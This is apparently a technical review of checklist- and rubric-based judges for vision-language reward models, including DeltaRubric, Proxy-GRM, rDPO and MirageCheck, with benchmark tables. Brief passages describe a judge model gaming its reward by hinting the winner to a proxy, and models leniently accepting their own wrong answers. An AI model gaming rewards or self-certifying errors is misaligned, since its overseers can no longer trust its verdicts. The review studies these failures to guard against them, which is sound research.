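If the model is right in three of eight attempts without the checklist and in six of eight with it, the checklist scores 0.375. A checklist that doesn't change how often the model is right scores zero, however high the model's accuracy. *C2* (2026) similarly scores rubrics by how they shift a judge's verdict, and uses those scores to choose training examples.

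Liu and colleagues describe DeltaRubric's training as "a multi-role reinforcement learning problem" that improves planning and verification together. The abstract does not specify the reward for either role, so it is unclear whether the planner is rewarded for a useful checklist or only for the verdict that follows.

### How much DeltaRubric improves the judge

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. Training raised overall accuracy on the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench by 22.6 points for the smaller model and 18.8 points for the larger one, or about 282 and 234 more correct verdicts.

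These are large gains, but small untrained models are likely to start low on a benchmark built largely from pairs that such models misjudged. Reporting overall accuracy instead of the macro-average could also matter. If the whole 22.6-point gain came from the hallucination pairs, the macro-average would rise by only 12.6 points. The abstract doesn't give the gain for each part.

The bigger uncertainty is how much of the gain comes from the checklist. An untrained model lacks both DeltaRubric's training and its checklist, so the more important comparison is with the same model trained on the same pairs to give direct verdicts. Liu and colleagues report that DeltaRubric largely outperforms "standard no-rubric baselines", but their abstract does not quantify this margin. It also does not include ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure what each contributes.

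The margin could be far smaller than 22.6 points, because training alone can raise a judge's score substantially. In *Rationale Matters*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older Alibaba model, scored 36.9% on VL-RewardBench when it followed rubrics it had written without special training. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 worked examples from a much larger model, it scored 69.5%. This rise of about 33 points came before they used reinforcement learning or rewarded the model for better rubrics. Both versions used rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show whether rubrics help, but it does show that a gain of 20 points over an untrained model could come mostly from training.

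Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, also lists Liu and colleagues' DeltaRubric at 59.7% on the general part of VL-RewardBench and 93.3% for safety on Multimodal RewardBench. It doesn't give the model size for either score. If the first figure is right, DeltaRubric gets about two in five of the general pairs wrong. Those pairs involve broad preferences as well as visible facts, so checks against the image may settle fewer of them.

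### Giving the rubric to a second judge

*Rationale Matters*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, offers another answer to the credit problem. If a rubric is good, a different judge who receives it should also reach the right verdict. The researchers call this property transferability and define it as

$$\text{Transferability}(\mathcal{R}) = \mathbf{1}\big[\phi(q, I, r_1, r_2, \mathcal{R}) = \mathcal{A}^*\big]$$

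where 𝓡 is the rubric, φ the second judge, *q* the question, *I* the image, *r* with subscripts 1 and 2 the two answers, and 𝓐* the answer that people preferred. The value is 1 if the second judge chooses correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The second judge, or proxy, stands in for any competent reader of the rubric.

Proxy-GRM, the judge under training, writes its rubric, evaluation and verdict in a single output. Its rubrics use weighted criteria such as "Descriptive Precision" and "Avoidance of Fabrication", which are much less specific than the items in DeltaRubric's checklists. In one published example, the worse answer wrongly mentions people unloading or moving items. Under a fabrication criterion, the judge looks for invented details in general, whereas a checklist item would have it check whether anyone in the picture is unloading anything.

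The researchers collected about 60,000 preference pairs from four existing datasets, after removing duplicates and pairs with only trivial differences. They had Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, write a rubric, an evaluation and a verdict for each pair. They kept about 25,000 outputs with the right verdict as worked examples, and used the other 35,000 pairs, including those the large model got wrong, for reinforcement learning.

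Both the proxy and the judge started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned the proxy on 5,000 of the worked examples, giving it the rubric as input and training it to write the evaluation and verdict. They never trained it to write rubrics, because they wanted it to follow the ones it received. They fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 other examples, training it to write the rubric as well.

The judge then went through GRPO with groups of seven outputs. For each output, the proxy received the judge's rubric along with the original image, question and answers, and chose a winner. At seven outputs for each of 35,000 pairs, this amounts to about 245,000 extra verdicts in one pass through the data. The total reward was

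$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward is +1 if the judge chooses correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The proxy reward does the same for the proxy's choice. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. For a well-formed output, the possible totals are:

| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 2.5 | 0.5 |
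| Judge wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 |

A judge that reaches the right verdict by luck, despite a misleading rubric, now gets much less credit than one that reaches it with a rubric that also works for the proxy. A judge that writes a good rubric but misapplies it still gets some credit.

The researchers also tried seven schemes in which the proxy's result changed the accuracy reward itself. For example, one gave the judge 1.5 for a right verdict if the proxy agreed and 0.5 if it didn't. All seven did worse than plain addition, and the one that penalised a double failure most heavily made training unstable. The researchers argue that addition keeps the credit for the rubric separate from the credit for the verdict, but this is only partly true. In standard GRPO, the sum becomes one advantage for the whole output, so a bad rubric or a bad verdict still lowers the credit for both.

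### What the proxy reward adds

The published results compare the same judge after reinforcement learning with and without a reward for its rubrics, a comparison missing from DeltaRubric's abstract. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench overall | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.3 | 87.5 | 62.8 | 69.5 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
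| With GRPO, no proxy | 61.8 | 92.4 | 59.3 | 72.2 | 85.3 | 80.6 |
| With GRPO and proxy | 68.5 | 93.1 | 60.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 |

The proxy reward adds 3.0 points on VL-RewardBench. The macro-average rises by 2.8 points, from 71.2% to 73.9%. The gain is only 0.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 2.4 points, or four of the 170 examples, on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. For the judge without a proxy, *Rationale Matters* gives two scores on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, 82.9% in its main table and 80.6% in its detailed one. The category results add up to 80.6%, but if 82.9% were correct, the proxy would have added nothing on that benchmark.

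The category scores for VL-RewardBench are consistent with a split of 482 general, 448 hallucination and 317 reasoning pairs, whereas the original split by Li and colleagues has 183 general and 749 hallucination pairs. The general and hallucination scores, and the macro-averages, are therefore not comparable with scores that use the original split. The difference does not affect overall accuracy.

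With those counts, the proxy reward adds 38 correct verdicts, 32 on general pairs, three on hallucination and three on reasoning. The researchers cite the judge's 93.1% on hallucination, against 85.7% for the rival judge R1-Reward, as a sign that proxy-guided rubrics are more sensitive to facts in the image. But their judge already scored 92.4% on that part without the proxy. Most of the improvement is on general pairs, where it is less obvious which criteria matter and a better rubric may help more.

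The gain also depends on how many examples the proxy was trained on. The judge reached 74.6% with 2,500 examples and 75.2% with 5,000, but only 72.8% with 7,500 and 73.2% with 10,000, barely better than without a proxy. The researchers suggest that larger samples include more ambiguous cases, which teach the proxy spurious patterns. They had no separate test of a proxy's quality and compared the four sizes on the same three benchmarks, so the headline figure is the best of several results on those benchmarks. The gain might well be smaller on a new set of pairs.

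### What makes a good proxy

The researchers repeated the training with eight different models as the proxy. These are the judge's resulting scores on VL-RewardBench:

| Proxy | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy-SFT (fine-tuned on 5,000 examples) | 75.2% |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.7% |
| R1-Reward | 73.5% |
| Proxy-RL (Proxy-SFT after further reinforcement learning) | 73.4% |
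| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.3% |
| None | 72.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no training in following rubrics provides half of the benefit. The 3-billion-parameter model provides almost none, and on MM-RLHF-RewardBench it lowers the judge's score to 76.5%. According to the researchers, the smaller model couldn't tell good rubrics from bad ones early in training, so its feedback was close to random.

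More surprisingly, reinforcement learning made the proxy less useful for training the judge. Proxy-RL was trained on 10,000 further pairs and rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the judge it helped to train scored 1.8 points lower than the one trained with Proxy-SFT. The two versions of UnifiedReward show the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to the same credit problem, now in the proxy, since a model rewarded only for verdicts can reach the right one through flawed reasoning. Proxy-RL may also have learned to rely less on the rubric, and a proxy that chooses correctly whatever the rubric contains can't be used to test rubrics, even if it judges very well.

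Averaging the rewards of two or three proxies left the judge less accurate than it was before reinforcement learning. The best combination reached 62.7%, down from 69.5%. The researchers argue that the proxies disagreed so often that the averaged reward became close to noise. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the judge still reached 72.3% with the 3-billion-parameter proxy alone, whose feedback they also describe as near random.

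### Rubrics in other hands

The researchers also tested the finished rubrics on judges that had not helped write them. Three models each used rubrics from different writers to judge the pairs in VL-RewardBench. The columns show the judging model's accuracy in per cent.

| Rubric written by | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | UnifiedReward-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.9 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
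| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.1 | 43.3 | 51.3 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 42.0 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Proxy-GRM, trained without a proxy | 52.3 | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Proxy-GRM, trained with Proxy-SFT | 54.1 | 66.8 | 69.9 |

Rubrics from the judge trained with a proxy work best for all three models, but most of the improvement comes from the rest of the training. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gains 23 points when it uses rubrics from the judge trained without a proxy instead of its own, and only another 0.4 when it uses rubrics from the judge trained with one. For the other two models, the proxy adds about 2 points.

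UnifiedReward-SFT's published score without any of these rubrics is 66.1%. The best rubrics raise that score by 3.8 points, the model's own rubrics lower it by 2.5, and those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lower it by 17. A judge can do much worse with a poor rubric than with none.

The apparent improvements are even larger on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B rises from about 40% to 74%, but the two scores seem to come from different versions of the test. The scores with untrained rubrics fit a total of 170 examples, while the 74% (73.79% unrounded) fits 145, the number left after removing the 25 video examples.

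A judge's accuracy depends on more than its rubrics. Proxy-GRM scores 75.2% with its own rubrics, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, scores only 54.1% with the same ones. The judge still has to find the relevant details in the image and decide how much they matter. Specific checklist questions should make those details easier to find, although this experiment doesn't test that.

Another weakness of defining quality by transferability is that the proxy receives the image and both answers, so it can often choose correctly without the rubric. If it would be right about two-thirds of the time without a rubric, as UnifiedReward-SFT is on VL-RewardBench, a rubric that had no effect on its choices would still get the full proxy reward in about two-thirds of cases. Comparing the proxy's choices with and without the rubric would correct for this but would take more computation.

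A rubric can also transfer because it gives away the judge's choice. "Prefer the answer that mentions a red fence" would lead almost any proxy to the chosen answer, even if the proxy ignored the photograph. Neither the accuracy reward nor the proxy reward penalises this. Freezing the proxy prevents it from learning a private code with the judge, but the judge can still learn to give hints that the proxy can already interpret. In the published examples, Proxy-GRM's criteria are general and don't name a winner. A checklist written for one pair of answers can reveal the winner more easily, because every item concerns something that one answer got right and the other may have got wrong.

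## Writing neutral items from a disagreement

A checklist can reveal which answer the planner prefers through the wording of an item or the choice of what to check. To avoid this, the planner needs a method for turning two prose answers into a few questions that favour neither. DeltaRubric's abstract doesn't describe its planner's method, but other researchers have published prompts and rules that cover most of the steps. Many of them worked on text-only tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about images.

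### From two answers to a list of questions

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a bus stop, and a user asks what is going on. Answer A is "A woman in a green coat is waiting at a bus stop with two suitcases. The sign above her reads Route 14." Answer B is "A woman in a blue coat is waiting at a bus stop, to the left of a bicycle. She has three suitcases and is on her way to the airport. The sign above her reads Route 41."

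The planner can work in four steps:

1. Split each answer into single claims that could each be true or false.
2. Match the claims in the two answers that concern the same thing.
3. Drop every claim that both answers make.
4. Turn each remaining difference into one question.

| Answer A | Answer B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is waiting at a bus stop | the same | dropped |
| Her coat is green | Her coat is blue | item on the coat's colour |
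| She has two suitcases | She has three suitcases | item on the number of suitcases |
| The sign reads Route 14 | The sign reads Route 41 | item on the sign's text |
| | There is a bicycle | item on whether there is a bicycle |
| | She is to the left of it | item on her position |
| | She is going to the airport | item on evidence for her destination |

Researchers first applied this kind of splitting to generated images. *TIFA* (2023) turns an image's text prompt into questions with expected answers, and a vision-language model then answers the questions from the generated image. Its benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) sorts the claims in a prompt into entities, attributes, relationships and properties of the whole image, and records which claims depend on others. In the bus-stop example, the item on the woman's position makes sense only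 if there is a bicycle. Without a record of that dependency, one invented bicycle would count against answer B twice.

Both methods treat the prompt as the truth, so the right answer to every question is known in advance. A judge comparing two answers about an image can't treat either one as the truth, because both may be wrong. *RLAIF-V* (2024) is closer to this case, because it splits a model's answers into claims and converts the claims into questions. A small language model is enough for both steps. *RLAIF-V* trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version. Collecting the examples took 1.2 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, and training took another half hour.

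The splitting can go wrong in several ways. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks claims in reports by AI research assistants, uses a second pass to repair badly split claims. The model must separate independent facts joined by "and", keep a qualifier with the claim it limits, and replace pronouns. For example, "She has three suitcases" would become "the woman at the bus stop has three suitcases", which is still clear if the photograph shows other women. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, warn their checklist-writing model against splitting too finely, because an answer could then fail several items for a single error.

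Matching takes more judgement, because "a green coat" and "a dark jacket" might describe the same garment or might be a real disagreement. Answers can also differ because one leaves something out. If B mentions a bicycle and A doesn't, an item about the bicycle can show whether B is right, but it can't show that A is wrong.

This makes it easy to write a lopsided list. Three of the six items above test claims that only answer B makes, because B says more. To avoid this, *RightDiff* (2026), which trains judges to compare responses to an instruction, prompts the model that lists the differences to include points in favour of each response. The researchers discard any list that favours only one. The list may have at most six differences, in order of importance, each with an exact quotation of up to 20 words from the response. A program can check for the quotation with a simple text search, which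 guards against invented differences.

If one answer is worse in every respect, an accurate list will be one-sided, so the model can only satisfy the balance rule by inventing a merit. The rule also makes the model decide which answer does better on each point, although the same prompt forbids it to hint at an overall preference. A planner for images can avoid both problems by listing what the answers claim and leaving the verifier to check which claims are true.

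### Wording the items

Two tests help to identify a neutral item. Someone who had the photograph but neither answer should be able to respond to it, and it should read the same if the answers changed places. "Is answer B right about the coat?" fails both. The badly worded items in this table fail in less obvious ways:

| Claim | Badly worded | Better | Effect of the bad wording |
|---|---|---|---|
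| Existence | Where is the bicycle? | Is there a bicycle in the picture? | It assumes that there is one. |
| Attribute | Is her coat really blue? | What colour is her coat? | It casts doubt on answer B. |
| Count | Are there three suitcases? | How many suitcases are there? | It tests only B's number, and a "no" doesn't make A's number right. |
| Spatial relation | Is she next to the bicycle? | From the camera's viewpoint, on which side of the bicycle is she? | The reply is "yes" on either side, so it can't test "left". |
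| Text in the image | Does the sign read Route 41? | What text is on the sign? | It supplies a reading that the verifier can accept without making out the digits. |
| Unsupported claim | Is she going to the airport? | What in the picture, if anything, shows where she is going? | It invites a guess based on the suitcases. |

Most of the better versions are open questions that mention neither answer's claim. The verifier has to get the fact from the image, and it can return a result that neither answer gave, such as four suitcases. A yes-or-no question about each number could also show that both answers are wrong, but this would take twice as many checks.

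Existence items can't be open in the same way. "What is beside the woman?" might get the reply "a bin", which is true but doesn't show whether there is a bicycle, so the item has to name the bicycle. A model that tends to reply "yes" will then favour answer B, even if the wording is neutral.

For unsupported claims, the item has to allow the reply that the image doesn't show the answer, because a yes-or-no question would not separate guesses from what the image shows. If nothing in the photograph indicates that the woman is going to the airport, answer B is presenting a guess as a fact, even though the guess may well be right.

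A rubric can be useful without neutral wording. The prompt in *EnGRICH* (2026) requires one to five decisive points, each of which must name Response A or Response B and make a claim about it. The researchers use these points to grade a judge's written critique, after removing its final choice. Definite claims about a specific answer help with that grading. The same list would work poorly as instructions for a verifier because it consists of conclusions.

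A planner's output can also favour one answer outside the checklist items. The prompt in *C2* tells the model to write a detailed analysis of the question and both answers before it chooses criteria and writes a specific question for each. The analysis may well improve the questions, but it will probably favour one of the answers, so a developer who wants a neutral checklist should pass only the questions to the judge.

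### Where the items can come from

A planner can also write items without comparing the two answers. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that brings together published ways of writing checklists, distinguish five kinds of generator:

| Generator | Source of the items | One list for each |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the question, sometimes with a reference answer | question |
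| Contrastive | answers of varying quality, or a preferred and a rejected answer | question |
| Inductive | reviewers' comments or other observations | dataset |
| Deductive | dimensions of quality that experts have defined | dataset |
| Interactive | people and models thinking aloud while they evaluate | dataset |

A list for a whole dataset can contain "Does the answer mention anything that isn't in the image?" but not "How many suitcases are there?" A direct generator can write more specific items, but it has to predict what the answers will disagree about. For example, if the user asks what is going on at the bus stop, a direct generator would be unlikely to write an item about the route number.

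DeltaRubric's planner is closest to a contrastive generator, but its checklist is useful only for the pair of answers it was written for. Most published contrastive methods use sample answers to identify what can go wrong in answering a question, then apply the resulting checklist to any answer to that question.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested whether sample answers lead to better checklists. Their direct method prompts a language model to write a checklist from an instruction alone. Their candidate-based method first has four smaller models answer the instruction, then asks the larger model to list every way in which an answer could fail. All items are yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it contains three commas. The researchers rated the lists for 50 instructions themselves, and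 GPT-4o rated the lists for 500. The scores are percentages:

| Checklists and raters | Natural | Objective | Comprehensive | One point per item | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, rated by people | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Candidate-based, rated by people | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| Direct, rated by GPT-4o | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

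Both sets of ratings favour the candidate-based lists overall. They differ on which method covers more of what matters, and only the human raters found a large difference in how well each item sticks to one point.

Viswanathan and colleagues then used the checklists for training, in a method they call reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. A judge scores pairs of responses item by item, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response for DPO. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, met every constraint on 71.4% of the instructions in FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. Training with direct checklists raised this to 72.8%, and training with candidate-based ones raised it to 75.3%. On the IFEval benchmark, candidate-based checklists raised the average from 77.3% to 78.6%, while direct ones lowered it to 76.9%. On the InFoBench benchmark, the two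 kinds of checklist did equally well.

A list of possible failures can still omit something too obvious to mention. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They fixed this by adding the same item to every checklist, which requires the response to address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone.

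Zhou and Tan got a different result when they used the two methods to pick winners. GPT-5 mini wrote checklists for 100 response pairs from RewardBench, a text benchmark, and GPT-5 scored the responses. With direct checklists, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With contrastive checklists, it scored higher in 70, lower in 16 and the same in 14. The five-pair gap is too small to show that direct checklists are better, but the result doesn't support the idea that sample answers help a judge choose.

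The ties are more informative. Neither generator had read the two responses being compared, so some of the checklists probably contained no item on which the responses differed. A checklist written from the disagreement avoids this problem because its items come from the points where the responses differ. Zhou and Tan didn't test that kind of checklist.

A judging method can also produce better training data without being better at identifying the preferred response. On the harder conversations in RewardBench, Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists identified the preferred response 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, a dedicated reward model. Yet training with Skywork lowered the FollowBench score from 71.4% to 69.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the checklists in the RewardBench test were written without sample answers, but it fits what Li, Fan and colleagues found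 for image answers.

### Checklists that include the right answers

The closest parallel for images is rDPO, a method by Yu and colleagues at Huawei. It generates a checklist from the image and the question, along with a reference answer if a trustworthy one exists, since an unreliable one could mislead the model. Several frontier models draft lists independently, and another model call merges them, keeping the items that most drafts include.

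The items have to follow four rules:

- **Atomic:** each item covers one point.
- **Comprehensive:** together, the items cover everything important in the question.
- **Precise:** no item is redundant or irrelevant to the question.
- **Objective:** each item rests on facts in the image, other evidence or a reference answer, not on taste.

Each item has a criterion, the right answer and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the question mainly asks for. Additional items cover other relevant facts, background knowledge or intermediate steps.

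A checklist can include more than the points on which two answers disagree. In one published example, the user asks for the molecular formula of allicin, a compound in garlic, but the picture shows a different molecule. The checklist includes an item on whether the answer points this out. Neither answer does, so the item doesn't help choose between them, and a planner working from their differences would never write it. The item is still useful for grading either answer alone.

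In the other, the user asks how many planes are visible. Both answers correctly give three, and one also names the planes. The checklist has an essential item on the number and three additional items on the names, so the longer answer wins. A list of disagreements would contain only the three names. The longer answer may deserve to win, but rewarding the names fits poorly with the rule about precision, since the user didn't ask what the planes were.

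Yu and colleagues tested the checklists on two open judges without training either of them. The larger one, Qwen3-VL-32B, has 32 billion parameters. The other, Qwen3-VL-30B, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. VisionArena and WildVision are collections of users' votes between two answers. The scores are accuracies in per cent:

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VisionArena | WildVision | Mean |
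|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75.8 | 65.5 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| with reasoning | 72.5 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| with checklist | 82.1 | 73.5 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| with reasoning | 81.2 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| with checklist | 83.0 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 74.9 |

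On VL-RewardBench, the checklist raises the 30-billion-parameter judge's score by 8.0 points, while free-form reasoning lowers it by 5.3. For the other judge, the checklist is only 0.3 points better than reasoning on that benchmark. Both judges do worse with a checklist on MLLM-as-a-Judge, possibly because people in that dataset often preferred the more informative answer, and with a list of facts, an answer earns credit only for information the list's author thought of.

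These gains are weaker evidence for checklists than they look, because the items include the right answers. If frontier models wrote the benchmark checklists, as they did the training ones, the small judge received an answer key from stronger models. It could improve by comparing each response with the key, without getting better at examining the image. The items in a disagreement checklist don't include answers, so the verifier has to find them. Giving the judge the same checklist with the answers removed would be a fair test of the questions alone.

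rDPO's main purpose is to produce training pairs. The model writes 32 responses to each question and a judge scores them on the checklist. A response can be the winner only if it gets full credit on the essential items, with one partial credit allowed. The loser must fail at least one essential item or get only partial credit on two. Yu and colleagues compared this with selecting pairs by outcome alone, and tested the trained model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on questions about diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning:

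| Training pairs | Diagrams (AI2D) | Charts (ChartQA) | Reasoning (M3CoT) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Selected by outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Selected by checklist | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

The two methods differ by 6.9 points, mostly because outcome selection made the model worse. Training on the checklist pairs added 1.6 points compared with no training. A separate experiment on Huawei's benchmark supports dividing the items into essential and additional ones. The full method scored 61.0, but without the rules about essential items it scored 58.4, slightly below the untrained model's 59.5.

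### Criteria from labelled preferences

Items can also come from pairs whose winner is already known. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does this for generated and edited images. A vision-language model receives a prompt, two images and the human choice, and explains the choice as a set of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion must make sense for one image on its own, so "the text is legible" would qualify but "has sharper text" would not.

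A second call to a model then applies the criteria to the same pair. If they don't lead to the image people preferred, the model revises them, up to five times. About 87% of the rubrics pass on the first attempt, and the researchers eventually discard fewer than 4%.

The high pass rate is weak evidence of the criteria's quality. The model knew the winner when it wrote them, and the check uses the same pair they were written to explain. The verifier can also choose well without the rubric, as could the proxy that helped train Proxy-GRM. On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between generated images, the study's three models were right between 67% and 77% of the time with no rubric.

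A new pair has no human choice to explain, so the researchers merge the verified criteria into one rubric for the whole task. Merging removes most of the criteria's precision. The rubric for generated images has themes such as lighting, texture and composition, with instructions to assess scene balance or overall aesthetic appeal.

The broad rubric still improved accuracy on HPDv3, from 67.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 72.4% to 76.1% for GPT-5, and from 76.6% to 78.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate run, Gemini scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one written by Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with its own, so the much smaller model's criteria produced nearly half the gain. The researchers tested only choices between images, so it is unknown whether criteria learned this way would help a judge choose between written answers about an image.

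### Differences that a check can't settle

Even with a perfect set of items, the judge still has to decide which errors matter more. Suppose answer A has the wrong route number and answer B has the wrong coat colour. The route number matters more to someone who wants to catch the bus, and the coat colour matters more to someone looking for the woman, but the judge can't tell from the photograph which of them asked the question.

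In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these two parts of a judgement perception and prioritisation. Perception is how a judge compares the answers on a particular quality, such as clarity or level of detail. Prioritisation is how much each quality counts towards the overall choice. They gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of text responses, and asked each model to pick an overall winner and to compare the responses separately on 87 qualities.

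Two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons, compared with 91.9% for two who chose the same winner. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and every judge with a consistent view found the other more insightful.

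The average overstates how reliable perception is. Cao and colleagues counted only comparisons on which each judge gave the same definite reply in both orders, which excluded many uncertain cases. Agreement also varied widely between qualities. Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, where chance would give about 50%. Image checklists deal mostly with factual accuracy. But "Which answer is more accurate?" is a broad question, and judges might agree more often on a narrower one, such as the number of suitcases.

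To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple model to each judge's choices:

$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma\big(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}\big)$$

Each *d* records how the judge compared the two responses on one quality, each *w* is the weight of that quality, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. When Cao and colleagues kept the comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset that had very predictable labels, the gain was 4.0 points. They also tried listing the six most important qualities in the prompt as a rubric, but learning weights for the same six worked better for three of four judges and about equally well for the fourth, presumably because a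 rubric doesn't control how much weight each judge gives each criterion.

A disagreement checklist can't use this remedy directly, because an item about one woman's coat appears only once. The 87 qualities are the same for every pair, so their weights can be learned from thousands of examples. A developer could instead learn weights for kinds of item, such as counts or unsupported claims, but those weights would still depend on whose preferences the labels reflect. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to win in their Nectar dataset but to lose in their PPE Best-of-K dataset.

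## Checking the items and reaching a verdict

Neutral questions help little if the verifier receives both answers before the photograph, because the more convincing answer may bias how it interprets the image. The developer therefore has to decide what to show the verifier and when. The developer also has to choose a rule for combining the verifier's replies into a verdict, and that choice can change which answer wins.

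### How models check their own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open vision-language models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then marked its own answers correct or incorrect in a fresh context, with no record of having written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken.

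Part of this is general leniency. To separate that from models' bias toward their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues had every model judge every model's wrong answers without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it.

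A model might favour its own answers simply because of their style. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers, but favoured their own wrong ones by a further 7.1 points on average. This extra preference was close to zero or negative for three of the six models, so this part of the finding is uncertain. The basic result is still a warning for designs such as DeltaRubric, in which one model fills both roles.

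The 71% figure is probably too high for ordinary photographs. On samples of everyday images, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often than on medical images.

Pointing the models to the right part of the image did not clearly help. When Jin and colleagues marked the relevant region with a box in 194 cases, the models' acceptance rate fell by 7.6 points for wrong answers, but also by 6.4 points for right ones. Cropping the image to the region reduced acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the question again didn't work either. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt corrected 125 and repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 1,138.

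A fact that settled the question did help. For 40 images, five models checked whether a marked region lay to the left or right of the middle, or above or below it. They were correct 48.3% of the time without help, 57.3% when given the deciding coordinate, and 44.3% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

The decisive coordinate helped surprisingly little. Even among outputs with a readable verdict, only 60.4% were right. A model can have the fact it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion, so a good check has to guard against errors both in the observation and in the step from evidence to verdict.

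### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues used these findings to design MirageCheck, a procedure that rechecks answers a model has already accepted. Suppose the question is where a shadow appears on a chest X-ray, and the model has accepted "the left lung".

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. Suppose it now replies "the right lung". This is the rival.
2. In the Contrast step, the model reads both answers but not the image, and turns their disagreement into a neutral question, such as "In which lung is the shadow?"
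3. In the Measure step, a fresh call to the model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records what it sees, and nobody may change the record afterwards.
4. In the Bind step, the model reads the record and the two answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer it had accepted. It picks the one that the record supports.

If Bind picks the accepted answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise MirageCheck withdraws it. The same model performs every step, with no extra training.

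The rival answer serves only to show what needs checking. In one comparison, counting it as a second vote left accuracy at 63.0%. Choosing by the recorded evidence raised accuracy to 64.3% and cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 63.2% to 48.3%, although in that test the model could also read the reasoning behind the rival answer.

A judge comparing two answers can start at MirageCheck's Contrast step because it already has a rival answer. MirageCheck's last step chooses between the two answers, but both may be wrong, so the judge should also be able to reply that the record supports neither.

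The table compares MirageCheck with other ways of checking. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a verifier that rejects everything gets 50%. The figures are percentages averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain check of the answer | 55.5 | 72.9 |
| Solving the question again, then comparing | 52.6 | 89.6 |
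| Writing findings first, then judging the answer | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| MirageCheck | 61.2 | 39.5 |

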